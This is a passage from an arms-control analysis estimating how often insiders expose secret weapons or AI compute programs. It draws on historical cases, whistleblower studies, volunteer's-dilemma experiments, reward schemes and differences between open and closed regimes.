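| Soviet biological, 1972 | 40,000 to 60,000, from the Federation of American Scientists and Alibek | 17 | Insider | Pasechnik, year 17 |
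| Iraq nuclear, 1982 | 27,000, from postwar estimates | 9 | Insider, then inspection | Engineer, year 9 |
| Iraq biological, 1985 | Assumed | 10 | Inspection and import records | Kamel, year 10 |
| Israel, 1958 | 2,700, from Vanunu | 2 | Aerial photographs | Vanunu, year 28 |
| South Africa, 1974 | 100 to 300 at the weapons site, from officials | 3 | Satellite | None proven |
| Taiwan, 1967 | Assumed | 9 or fewer | Foreign intelligence | Chang, about year 17 (recruited) |
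| Libya, 1995 | Assumed | About 5 | Insider in the supply network, then a ship search | Tinner, about year 5 (recruited) |
| Iran, 1985 | Assumed | 17 | Opposition group | Disputed |
| Syria, 2001 | Assumed | 6 | Stolen photographs | Disputed |

An insider was the first to reveal the program in at most three of the nine cases. In Iraq's nuclear program, this happened only after the country had lost a war. In Libya's, the insider worked for the supplier rather than the government, and foreign services were already watching his employer. Only the Soviet bioweapons scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, in peacetime and without a foreign service recruiting him, gave outsiders their first solid knowledge of a program's true extent. In Israel, Taiwan and Iraq's biological program, the insider confirmed or added to what outsiders already knew. For South Africa, Iran and Syria, claims of an insider source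 remain unproven.

The US National Academies have called human sources the surest way to locate a hidden store of warheads or bomb material. The nine cases are consistent with that, since such a store needs few people and gives off few signals. But in those cases, cameras and paperwork were at least as effective as human sources at exposing whole programs.

### A pooled rate

Estimating a rate from these cases requires measuring the time from the start of each program's secret work to the first insider report. If no report came, the period ends when the government admitted the program or the hidden site became public. Those programs are censored cases, which add person-years but no reports. If every insider who knows about the secret work has the same constant chance of reporting each year, the best estimate of that chance is the number of reports divided by the total person-years.

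The number of witting insiders is a guess for every program. For the Soviet Union, the low figure is based on the share with top clearance at Vector, and the high figure counts all the scientists. For Israel, the low figure is the 150 people with access to the plutonium plant, and the high figure is everyone at Dimona.

| Program | Witting insiders (low / middle / high) | Years counted | Person-years, middle figure | Reports |
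|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological | 300 / 2,000 / 9,000 | 17 | 34,000 | 1 |
| Iraq nuclear | 300 / 1,000 / 7,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 1 |
| Iraq biological | 100 / 200 / 400 | 10 | 2,000 | 1 |
| Israel | 150 / 500 / 2,700 | 28 | 14,000 | 1 |
| South Africa | 100 / 200 / 400 | 19 | 3,800 | 0 |
| Taiwan | 100 / 200 / 500 | 17 | 3,400 | 1 (recruited) |
| Libya | 50 / 100 / 300 | 5 | 500 | 1 (recruited) |
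| Iran | 100 / 300 / 1,000 | 17 | 5,100 | 0 |
| Syria | 50 / 100 / 300 | 6 | 600 | 0 |
| Total | | | 72,400 | 6 |

There were six reports over 72,400 person-years, a rate of about 8 per 100,000 person-years. Without the two recruited agents, Chang and Tinner, the rate is 5.5 per 100,000.

Six is a small number, and chance alone could have made it three or ten. The usual way to allow for this is the exact Poisson interval, the range of expected numbers that could reasonably have produced the number observed. For six reports, the 95 percent interval is 2.2 to 13.1. If the expected number were 2.2, six or more reports would occur only one time in forty, and if it were 13.1, six or fewer would be just as rare. Dividing both ends by 72,400 gives a range of 3 to 18 in 100,000.

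The answer also depends on what is counted. In the next table, the row for disputed insiders treats Gerhardt, the Iranian general and the source for Natanz as genuine. Another row counts each program's time only until outsiders first detected it by any means, which excludes insiders who only confirmed a known program.

| Choice | Reports | Person-years | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
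| Recruited agents included | 6 | 72,400 | 8 | 3 to 18 |
| Recruited agents left out | 4 | 72,400 | 5.5 | 1.5 to 14 |
| Disputed insiders added | 9 | 72,400 | 12 | 6 to 24 |
| Clock stops at first outside detection | 3 | 54,600 | 5.5 | 1 to 16 |
| Soviet program left out | 5 | 38,400 | 13 | 4 to 30 |
| All headcounts at the low figure | 6 | 18,850 | 32 | 12 to 69 |
| All headcounts at the high figure | 6 | 332,000 | 2 | 0.7 to 4 |

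For the enrichment plant, which has 600 witting person-years over five years, the first row gives a 5 percent chance of a report, with an interval of about 2 to 10 percent. The estimate would be 17 percent with the low headcounts and 1 percent with the high ones.

These figures are close to the working rate of 1 in 10,000 estimated from leak referrals and corporate fraud. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two calculations share no data. But both relied on a guess at how many people knew, and if the middle headcounts used here are too low, the rate would be well under 1 in 10,000.

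### Where the estimate is weak

Headcounts affect the rate more than anything else in the last table. Moving all nine headcount guesses from low to high changes the rate by a factor of about 18, while the sampling interval in the first row spans a factor of six. The errors would partly cancel, because the guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the Soviet program limits this by supplying nearly half of the person-years. Its staff also grew over time, so using a late headcount for all 17 years probably makes the rate too low.

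A constant rate fits the Soviet case badly. After 17 years without a known report, three people defected in about three years: Pasechnik, another scientist from his institute in 1992, and Alibek. With 2,000 witting insiders, that is a rate of 50 per 100,000 insiders per year, which should have produced about 17 reports in the first 17 years. An average over the whole period is therefore too high for the years when the Soviet state was strong and too low for the years when it was collapsing. Leaving out the disputed cases, eight people reported, and five of them (the three Soviet defectors, the Iraqi engineer and Kamel) did so after their government had lost a war or while it was losing control.

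The reports also came late. The earliest came about five years after the program began, the latest after 28, and half after 17 years or more. Rotblat had argued that a secret nuclear weapons program would need so many specialists that the government's own citizens would probably report it early, before the government could benefit from the violation. Nobody in these nine programs reported that early, but this is only weak evidence against his argument. On the middle figures, the nine programs together had about 4,600 witting insiders, or 18,400 person-years over their first four years. At the pooled rate, one would expect 1.5 reports in that time, and the chance of seeing none is about 22 percent. New programs are also smaller than mature ones, which makes the lack of early reports even less surprising. So these cases can't settle whether insiders mostly decide early on whether to report.

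Rotblat assumed that people who reported would have legal protection and an international authority to report to. None of the six had either. They went to a foreign government, a foreign army or a newspaper, and Kamel spoke to the UN inspectors only once he was in Jordan. The pooled rate therefore measures how often insiders reported when they had to flee, spy or break the law to do so. It can't show how many others would have written to an inspectorate if a treaty had given them one.

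Three of the six insiders held senior posts. Pasechnik ran an institute, Chang was second in command of another, and Kamel had run a whole industry. Suppose that the Soviet program had 100 people at that level at any time and each other program had 20. That makes about 3,900 person-years, so three reports would be a rate of nearly 80 per 100,000 person-years, against 4 per 100,000 for everyone else. Senior people knew more, were more likely to travel abroad, and were the ones a foreign intelligence service would most want. The guess of 20 could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and three reports are few, but the senior rate would probably still be much higher. If so, a government gains less from cutting staff than the formula suggests, because it can't cut the people at the top.

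That may be part of the reason why large programs were not exposed sooner than small ones. The Soviet program was larger than Syria's or Libya's, yet it lasted 17 years before an insider exposed it, while outsiders found the other two in about six years. Bollfrass compared American, British and German intelligence estimates of nuclear programs with what later came to light, and found that the estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programs. His result doesn't refute the link between headcount and exposure, because he measured how well analysts judged a program's progress, not whether they knew it existed. But it does make it harder to assume that a program's size will lead to its discovery.

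The count of recruited agents is almost certainly too low, since intelligence services may hide their sources for decades. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarized a *New Yorker* report on defectors from Iran's nuclear program who worked with the CIA. In that summary, Gary Samore, a former Obama administration official, said that American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had felt confident because the CIA knew the program thoroughly, down to facility blueprints. He could not link any piece of that knowledge to an individual defector. If even one of these defectors was reporting before August 2002, Iran moves from the censored cases to the reported ones, and the pooled rate rises from 8 to about 10 in 100,000. A few more such discoveries, in Iran or elsewhere, would affect the rate as much as the dispute over Natanz.

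### Programs that nobody found

Any list of past secret programs omits those that are still secret. However, this sample is better than the one Grimes used, because outsiders found most of these programs without an insider's help, so a program did not need a leaker to be included.

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The same method can estimate the number of secret weapons programs, with the programs insiders reported as the first catch and the programs outsiders found by other means as the second. Satellites, inspectors, rivals and spies found six programs (Israel, South Africa, Taiwan, Iran, Syria and Iraq's biological program), and insiders also reported three of those. If insiders report about half of all programs, and they reported six, there were about twelve in all. Nine are on the list,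 so about three are missing.

The method assumes that the two kinds of discovery are independent, and they probably aren't. A program that is badly hidden from satellites may also be badly hidden in other ways, in which case the true number of missing programs is higher than three. The number would be lower if inspectors would have found Iraq's calutrons without the engineer, and the search of the ship would have exposed Libya without Tinner. Counting those two programs as found both ways lowers the estimated total to just under ten.

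Three missing programs of average size would add about 24,000 person-years and no reports, lowering the pooled rate from 8 to 6 in 100,000. Halving the rate would take 72,400 hidden person-years, equal to two more programs on the Soviet scale or about 36 the size of Iraq's biological one. That many undiscovered nuclear programs would be surprising. Bomb material is hard to make without large or conspicuous plants, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that no state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also lists seven members that tried, including Yugoslavia and South Korea, whose efforts the IAEA failed to notice at the time. Small programs that end early can therefore go unnoticed by inspectors and be missing from a list like this one.

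Other kinds of weapons work leave less evidence to find. Allison and Herzog note that a state that already has the material can assemble a weapon in small laboratories that are difficult to observe. Germ weapons need no rare material at all, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on them for 17 years before outsiders grasped the scale. If Pasechnik had not defected, Western governments might have learned the truth only when the Soviet Union fell. A government that stayed in power and had no defectors could have run a program of a few hundred people over the same years without it appearing in these tables.

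## How penalties, rewards and other insiders change the rate

An analyst needs a model of how one insider decides, and a way to extend it to a whole staff, to predict how many more insiders would report if a treaty paid them or how many fewer would if a government doubled the prison term for talking. An average rate from past weapons programs isn't enough to predict either change.

### One insider's choice

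Suppose the engineer at the hidden enrichment plant is thinking of writing to the inspectorate. She places some value, *v*, on seeing the plant exposed, perhaps because she thinks it will start a war or because she hates the director. The inspectorate may offer a reward, *r*. On the other side is the chance *q* that the security police identify her, multiplied by the penalty *L*, and a cost *k* that she pays even if they never do, such as exile or lost work. In the simplest model she reports if:

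*v* + *r* > *qL* + *k*

All the terms need a common unit, such as years of the insider's pay. Suppose prison would be as bad for her as losing 20 years' pay, her chance of being caught is 30 percent, and leaving her job and country would be as bad as losing three years' pay. Her expected loss from reporting is then 0.3 × 20 + 3 = 9 years' pay. With no reward, she reports only if exposing the plant is worth more than that to her.

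The reporting rate *p* depends on how *v* varies among insiders and over time. Suppose each insider's *v* changes from year to year as she learns more about the plant, quarrels with a manager or reads about a crisis abroad. Then *p* is the chance that her *v* exceeds the threshold in a given year. A heavier penalty raises the threshold and lowers *p*, by an amount that depends on how many people have extreme motives.

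The table shows the rate under two assumptions, both chosen so that a threshold of nine years' pay gives the working rate of 1 in 10,000. In the first, strong motives are very rare, and each 2.25 years' pay added to the threshold divides the rate by ten. In the second, a few insiders have extremely strong motives, and doubling the threshold divides the rate by only four.

| Situation | Value needed (years' pay) | Reports per million insider-years, strong motives very rare | Reports per million insider-years, a few zealots |
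|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty doubles | 15 | 0.2 | 36 |
| Chance of being caught doubles | 15 | 0.2 | 36 |
| Chance of being caught halves | 6 | 2,150 | 225 |
| A reward worth three years' pay | 6 | 2,150 | 225 |
| Even odds that inspectors ignore the report | 18 | 0.01 | 25 |

For the plant's 120 witting insiders, halving the chance of being caught raises the five-year chance of a report from 6 percent to 73 percent under the first assumption and to 13 percent under the second. So an analyst who knew exactly what insiders risk by reporting would still need to know how common extreme motives are to predict the effect of a new penalty. Insiders in harsh states did report, which fits the second assumption better. But most of them acted while abroad or when their government was losing control, so their risk may have been lower than the written law suggests.

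The last row includes her doubt that anyone will act on her letter, which the simple inequality leaves out. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that someone will, exposure has to be worth twice as much to her before she will take the risk.

If people's values never change, the reporting rate in the model instead falls over time, because anyone whose value exceeds the threshold reports soon after learning the secret and everyone else stays silent for good.

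### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some evidence on these terms. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence the most common. About three quarters took place in the United States.

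At least 26 of the 30 apparently acted for moral reasons. At least ten also bore a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. People have reason to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker checked several accounts of each case. They also cite a 2010 study of people who had sued drug companies under a law that gives successful claimants 15 to 25 percent of the money recovered. Even those people named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

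Employers or others retaliated against 17 to 20 of the 30, and four (13 percent) received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Reporting harmed the careers of roughly half. Before they acted, at least 13 feared retaliation and at least five feared legal consequences. At least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said, which is the worry described in the last row of the table.

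Only four of the 30 (13 percent) sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner were later identified. The share is probably much higher among whistleblowers in general, because an anonymous source rarely becomes famous enough to appear on a list. Beri and Baker suspect that distress also impaired some people's judgement about protecting themselves.

A more serious problem for estimating *p* is that the sample includes only people who reported and eventually succeeded. The study can therefore show what reporters had in common but not how they differed from colleagues who kept quiet. If 87 percent of the silent colleagues were also morally troubled, a moral motive would not help predict who reports. The timing of the reports fits the version of the model in which people's values are fixed and most of those who will ever report do so early. At least 20 of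 the 30 first spoke up, inside or outside the organization, within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

### Catching reporters or punishing them harder

In the simple inequality, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of catching the reporter. Several adjustments make that chance matter more than the penalty.

People usually care less about years that are further away. If the engineer discounts each year in prison by 5 percent relative to the one before, a 40-year sentence is only 38 percent worse than a 20-year one. Doubling the sentence then raises her threshold from 9 to about 11.3 rather than 15. Under the assumption that strong motives are very rare, doubling the sentence cuts the reporting rate to a tenth of its starting level, while doubling the chance of being caught cuts it to less than a four-hundredth. A state that already threatens life imprisonment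 or death can't double the penalty. Much of the cost listed in the table as unavoidable, such as dismissal, falls only on people the government identifies, so raising the chance of identification raises that cost too.

Criminologists commonly make the same claim about ordinary crime, that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. But an engineer who flees before she reports has already given up her home, while an uncaught burglar loses nothing. Evidence about whistleblowers is thinner. Richter and Kusner cite several workplace studies in which employees who expected retaliation were less likely to say they would report, but those studies measure intentions and don't separate the likelihood of retaliation from its harshness. The greater weight of certainty therefore comes mostly from the arithmetic.

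If this is right, it helps outsiders, who can't shorten a foreign prison sentence but can make a reporter harder to identify. It also complicates the basic formula, because a smaller staff gives the police fewer suspects, so *q* rises and each remaining insider becomes less likely to talk.

### Leaving it to somebody else

The engineer also knows that if a colleague reports, she gets what she wants without the risk. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and described it as a social trap. Each of *N* people decides separately whether to act. If at least one does, everybody gains a benefit *b*, but each person who acts bears a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything.

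Suppose everyone acts with the same probability, *x*. In equilibrium, a person must be indifferent between acting, which is worth *b* − *c*, and waiting, which is worth *b* multiplied by the chance that one of the other *N* − 1 people acts:

*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *x*)^(*N*−1)]

Solving for *x* gives 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)), so the chance that at least one person acts is:

1 − (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

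The table assumes that the cost is half the benefit. Its last column applies the independent formula with each person's chance of acting held at 7.4 percent, the level for a group of ten.

| People | Each person's chance of acting | Chance that someone acts | Chance that someone acts if each stays at 7.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 54% | 54% |
| 120 | 0.6% | 50% | over 99.9% |
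| 1,000 | 0.07% | 50% | over 99.9% |

In the independent formula, adding people eventually makes a report almost certain. In Diekmann's game, each person's chance of reporting falls so fast as the group grows that the chance of any report drops slightly and settles at 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of reporting and *b* is the benefit to each person of a report. A large group has a 95 percent chance of producing a report only if the benefit is about 20 times the cost. If the game described insiders well, Melman's argument that a large evasion needs too many people to stay secret would fail.

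### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments support half of the theory. In the largest laboratory test, *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia played the game once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. The predicted shares in the table come from Diekmann's formula.

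| Group size | €5 cost: predicted | €5 cost: volunteered | €8 cost: predicted | €8 cost: volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| About 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

People in large groups volunteered many times more often than the theory predicts, and all 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Among groups of three, only 67 percent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 percent at the higher. The two largest sizes had only one group at each cost, so their success is weak evidence by itself, but other work agrees. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often as groups grew, as predicted, but that larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, the opposite of the prediction. They attribute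 this to random variation in people's choices and to differences between individuals.

Online workers did not free-ride more in larger teams. In *Willingness to Volunteer Among Remote Workers Is Insensitive to the Team Size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2022) offered more than 2,000 people on a German job platform the chance to do an extra round of rating comments. If one team member did it, the whole team earned a €0.90 bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

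The workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that these workers did not want to look selfish, even to themselves. An insider who believes that her colleagues are all loyal might keep quiet for a similar reason, and one who hears of a defection might defect too. Reports would then cluster. For a given average rate, clustering leaves more programs with no report, so the formula that assumes insiders act independently would overstate the chance of at least one report.

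Differences between people explain much of the gap between theory and behavior. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, ran a game in which one player lost money every second until a bystander paid to stop it. A lone bystander usually helped at once, but most waited several seconds when there were two bystanders, and longer when there were four. Even so, victims with more bystanders got help sooner and more often. About 30 percent of the participants never helped, so a lone bystander would fail to help nearly a third of the time, while all four bystanders in a group would be people who never help less than 1 percent of the time. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that some people dislike unknown odds and derives a similar mixture in large groups, where some people always volunteer and others never do.

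Delay is a problem for arms control even when someone eventually reports. Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84 percent succeeded, but in two thirds of those groups the volunteer acted only in the last moments. An engineer who expects a colleague to speak up might put off writing to the inspectorate until the first bomb is nearly ready, leaving inspectors little time to act.

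### Which model fits a secret program

The volunteers in these experiments risked a few euros or a few minutes, not prison, so the results are better evidence on how people respond to one another than on how often an insider would report. In the most relevant experiment, from *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019), one player in a bargaining game divided a pot of money, and only some of the others knew its size. When a single insider could reveal the size, close to 60 percent did. When a second insider could also reveal it, and neither stood to gain, only 20 percent did.

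If two insiders decide separately, the chance that at least one speaks is 36 percent, well below the 60 percent for a lone insider, so adding a second insider made exposure less likely. Adding a second insider did not have this effect when insiders stood to gain money by speaking.

The outcome therefore depends on why insiders report. An engineer who only wants the plant exposed can leave the reporting to somebody else, but one who wants a reward, revenge or a clear conscience has to do it himself. Most of the 30 whistleblowers had moral motives, which seems to put them among those who could free-ride. However, between 20 and 33 percent were complicit in the wrongdoing, and people who are complicit may need to report it themselves to feel absolved.

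Free-riding also makes sense only if someone else is likely to report. At the working rate of 1 in 10,000, there is only about a 1.2 percent chance that any of the engineer's 119 witting colleagues will report in a given year, so she gains almost nothing by waiting for them. The rate may be low only because everyone is waiting, but that would require a coincidence. For Diekmann's game to give the 6 percent five-year chance that the working rate implies, every insider's loss from reporting would have to be about 94 percent of the benefit. Nearly everyone would probably lose far more by reporting than they would gain, with a rare person as the exception. The independent formula describes that situation better.

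Diekmann's game should fit better when willing insiders are common and know about one another, such as engineers at an AI company who openly object to a project and would be legally protected if they reported it. It may also fit insiders who assume that foreign satellites have already found the site. In these cases, an analyst who doubles the headcount should not double the expected number of reports.

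The nine past weapons programs are a loose test of whether free-riding lowers the reporting rate in large staffs. Using the middle headcount estimates, the Soviet biological program, which was the largest, had less than a quarter of the combined reporting rate of the other eight, as free-riding would predict. But if the rate were the same in every program, the Soviet program would still have had at most one of the six reports by chance about one time in seven, and fear of the KGB could explain the rest of the gap.

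Groups can also solve the problem by relying on the member with the least to lose. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* describes games in which one member loses less by acting than the others would, and groups tend to settle on that person. In a weapons program this might be a scientist with a conference abroad or a technician about to emigrate. If the government lets neither travel, the others may lose the person they were relying on. Insiders might also share the risk by disclosing the program together. The sociologists Weesie and Franzen predicted that people volunteer more often when volunteers share the burden, though still less often in larger groups. But colleagues would first have to discuss the idea, which is itself dangerous in a secret program.

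### Paying for reports

A reward lowers the threshold in the decision model, and evidence from the bargaining game suggests that it also reduces free-riding. The 2016 version of that study, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* by Grimm, Choo and colleagues, concluded that policy should make sure insiders expect a gain and need not otherwise worry about free-riding. A prize for only the first report, like the million dollars Szilard suggested, would also give insiders a reason to hurry.

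According to Beri and Baker, a 2023 review of experiments found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing when they expect payment. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives. The best-known real scheme, run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pays 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from a tip, and it recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. It is unclear from that total how many people would have come forward without payment. In the sample of 30, only four used a legal channel that could have paid them, and money may have been the sole motive of just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

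Economic theory suggests that rewards for exposing secret weapons or compute programs should be very large. In the law professor Yehonatan Givati's models, as Beri and Baker summarize them, the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's gain from breaking the law and with the reporter's personal losses. Both are extreme when a state hides a weapon, and AI researchers also stand to lose a lot because they may give up exceptional salaries. The reward must be smaller than the fine, or the offender and the informant could stage a violation and split the difference. A treaty body may have no fine to share, so the member states would have to fund rewards themselves. Staged violations would not be a concern in that case, because no government would break an arms treaty to collect a reward.

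Money also attracts bad tips. The commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker note that critics consider its team of 30 to 50 people far too small. Slow or careless sorting discourages honest insiders, because it lowers the chance that anyone acts on a report. Because a reward is worth little to someone in prison, payment to an insider in a closed state probably has to come with a way out for her and her family.

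### Reports that the reporter can deny

A reporter is safer if her government can't tell whether anyone reported at all. An experiment in a Bangladeshi clothing company suggests that this kind of protection can have a large effect on reporting. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers by phone about abuse by their supervisors (2,245 workers, according to VoxDev, a development economics site). For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of "no" answers as complaints, so a complaint on file no longer proved that the worker had made one.

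The estimated share of garment workers reporting physical harassment rose from 1.5 to about 6 percent, and the share reporting sexual harassment rose from 1.8 to nearly 7 percent. Reports of threats rose by less than half, from 9.9 to about 14 percent. If the same protection quadrupled the reporting rate at the enrichment plant, the five-year chance of a report would rise from 6 to 21 percent. The garment workers risked their jobs rather than their freedom, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

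Richter and Kusner apply the idea to choosing which site to inspect. The inspectorate keeps a running count of reports for each site, adds random noise to every count, and visits the site with the highest noisy total. It then resets that site's count to zero. A number *δ* sets how strongly the scheme hides individual reports. If *δ* is 0.1, a government that knows the whole procedure and watches every visit gains at most five percentage points in its chance of correctly guessing whether somebody filed a particular report. A person who files several reports gets proportionally less protection.

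A cruder method is to sometimes ignore the reports and pick a site by lottery. Richter and Kusner prove that this helps the inspectorate very little. With 20 sites and *δ* at 0.1, inspectors would have to use the lottery almost 90 percent of the time. They would visit the most-reported site in about 15 percent of rounds, compared with 5 percent if they always used the lottery. Noisy counts do better when one site attracts many more reports than the others, because the gap eventually exceeds the noise.

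A covert program may produce only one report, however, and the protection then hinders detection. Under the mathematical definition that Richter and Kusner use, a single report can't raise the chance that inspectors visit the site by more than *δ*, or ten percentage points in this example. The scheme would need to raise the reporting rate about tenfold for reports to prompt as many visits as they would if inspectors always followed up a credible letter. The rise in the Bangladeshi survey was at most fourfold. This comparison is a little unfair to the scheme, because its random visits would expose some programs without any report, but a treaty with few expected informants would probably need weaker protection than a regulator of many companies.

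Richter and Kusner tested their method only in simulations. It also relies on the inspectorate to keep the reports secret, so a government with an agent inside the inspectorate could read the engineer's letter.

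## How estimates should differ by type of government

The working rate of 1 in 10,000 describes insiders in a country with a free press and ordinary courts. A government that hides a weapons program may allow neither. An analyst can adjust for this by multiplying the rate by a regime multiplier, *m*, which is how often insiders report under that government relative to how often they would in an open society. If *m* is 0.1, they report a tenth as often.

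Suppose a program has 2,000 witting insiders and runs for five years, or 10,000 person-years. The chance of at least one report is 63 percent in an open society, 10 percent with *m* at 0.1, and 1 percent with *m* at 0.01. With *m* at 0.01, the chance would reach 63 percent only if the program had 200,000 witting insiders.

### What a government changes for its insiders

A dictatorship may let its scientists travel, and a democracy may jail people for leaking, so it makes sense to estimate the effect of each condition separately.

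Heavier penalties lower the rate at which insiders report, and closed states can also threaten an insider's relatives. If an engineer flees abroad, the state can still punish the parents she left behind. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that China executed about 30 people in the two years from late 2010. Former American officials said that number included CIA sources and others "in their orbit." This suggests that people close to a source are also in danger, but it doesn't show how much a threat to relatives reduces reporting when the insider already faces death.

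Surveillance of staff lowers the reporting rate by making it easier to identify whoever reported. Portnoy noted that the Communist Party reached deep into everyday Soviet life and that its internal discipline stood above state law, so repealing the secrecy laws would not have removed the fear of punishment. WMD Junction reports that Chinese government servers log every visit to every website. By contrast, the FBI named suspects in only 14 of 183 leak referrals, or 8 percent. If a closed state could identify 80 percent of its reporters, the earlier decision model would put its reporting rate about 17 times lower if a few insiders are zealots, and more than a million times lower if strong motives are very rare. Because the result depends so heavily on how common strong motives are, the model can't supply a value for *m*.

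Insiders are more likely to expose a program if they are free to travel, because they can talk more safely abroad and foreign services can approach them more easily there. A guest on the podcast Darknet Diaries said that the CIA had recruited and met its Iranian sources far more often outside Iran than inside it, in places such as Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. Portnoy doubted that a treaty could provide the same safety by promising to resettle insiders who report violations, because a hostile government could refuse to let them leave.

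Access to the press or to foreigners also raises the rate of exposure, and phones have made it easier to get around a censored press. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, by Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, the Egyptian contributor recalls that in early 2012, Facebook users reported a theft of radioactive material from a planned nuclear plant hours before the state media did. But an engineer who posted about a plant known to only 120 people would be much easier to find than those users.

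Insiders are less likely to expose a program they believe is legitimate, in open and closed states alike. The Indian contributor argues that many people in developing countries are strongly nationalist and see arms control as a tool of Western domination. The Egyptian contributor wonders whether promoting citizen reporting in the Middle East, where many people resent Israel's nuclear monopoly, might lead some of them to hide what they know. How a treaty came about may matter too. Portnoy cites a study of arms agreements between 1919 and 1939, which found that states broke treaties imposed on them and mostly kept those they had negotiated. That finding is about governments, but a worker who thinks a treaty humiliates his country also has less reason to help enforce it.

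The number of people a government lets in on the secret affects the headcount and shouldn't also change *m*. Portnoy quotes a 1966 account of Soviet secrecy in which even high officials knew only part of the total picture, which would make the witting share smaller than in an open country. If an analyst has already reduced the witting share for this reason, reducing *m* too would count the same effect twice.

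Multiplying separate guesses for each of the other five conditions would probably give too low an estimate, because the conditions overlap. If each one cut the rate to a third, multiplying them would cut it to 1/243 of its original value. But taking away a passport makes no difference to someone who already keeps quiet for fear of execution, and the people who would still talk are those least affected by threats.

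### The polls of 1958

In March 1958, William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, had pollsters interview 3,629 people in six countries for Melman's study of inspection. They asked three questions:

- whether people favored a worldwide organization that would inspect every country to make sure that none made nuclear bombs or missiles
- whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them
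- whether they would personally report someone in their own country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons

| Country | People interviewed | Favor inspection | Favor a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
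| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |

Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next because each one demanded more of people. It did in most countries, but in the United States it rose. Some Americans opposed inspection because they didn't trust the Russians to comply, yet said they would report violations because people should obey the law. This suggests that a legal duty to report might lead some people to report violations even if they don't care about disarmament. In all six countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report. Of the 51 scientists and engineers in the sample, 84 percent were willing to report, compared with 69 percent of everyone else.

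The samples were unrepresentative. In Japan, 43 percent of those interviewed were college graduates, and the Indian poll included few women and covered areas with only about a quarter of the population. Portnoy pointed to a bigger flaw in the third question, which asked about "someone" making weapons. Nobody knows how many people took that to include their own government, and exposing a criminal gang is different from exposing the state.

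Willingness to report ranged from 50 to 83 percent across the six countries. All six held elections, so the polls don't show how far willingness falls in a dictatorship. Evan could not poll the Soviet Union, and Melman thought answers there would have been nearly impossible to interpret, because people could not safely disagree with the government. Portnoy mentions a similar 1964 survey in Norway, which also found that an overwhelming share of people would cooperate. The 2023 survey of employees in more than 40 countries asked about misconduct at work, where the culprit is usually the employer.

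The gap between what people told pollsters and what insiders did is much larger than the gap between countries. The nine past weapons programs had about 4,600 witting insiders at any one time, and six people reported. If half of the insiders had reported, in line with the British poll answers, there would have been about 2,300 reports. The comparison overstates how far off the polls are, because those insiders had no inspectorate to write to and no law to protect them, but it is still a reason not to use poll results as a measure of *m*.

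### Fear and grievance

Some analysts think outsiders can infer almost nothing from silence in a closed state. Melman came close to this view, writing that a government that ruled by terror could silence even people who resented its weapons program, and that unless Soviet conditions changed, inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectors. If he was right, *m* could be 0.01 or lower.

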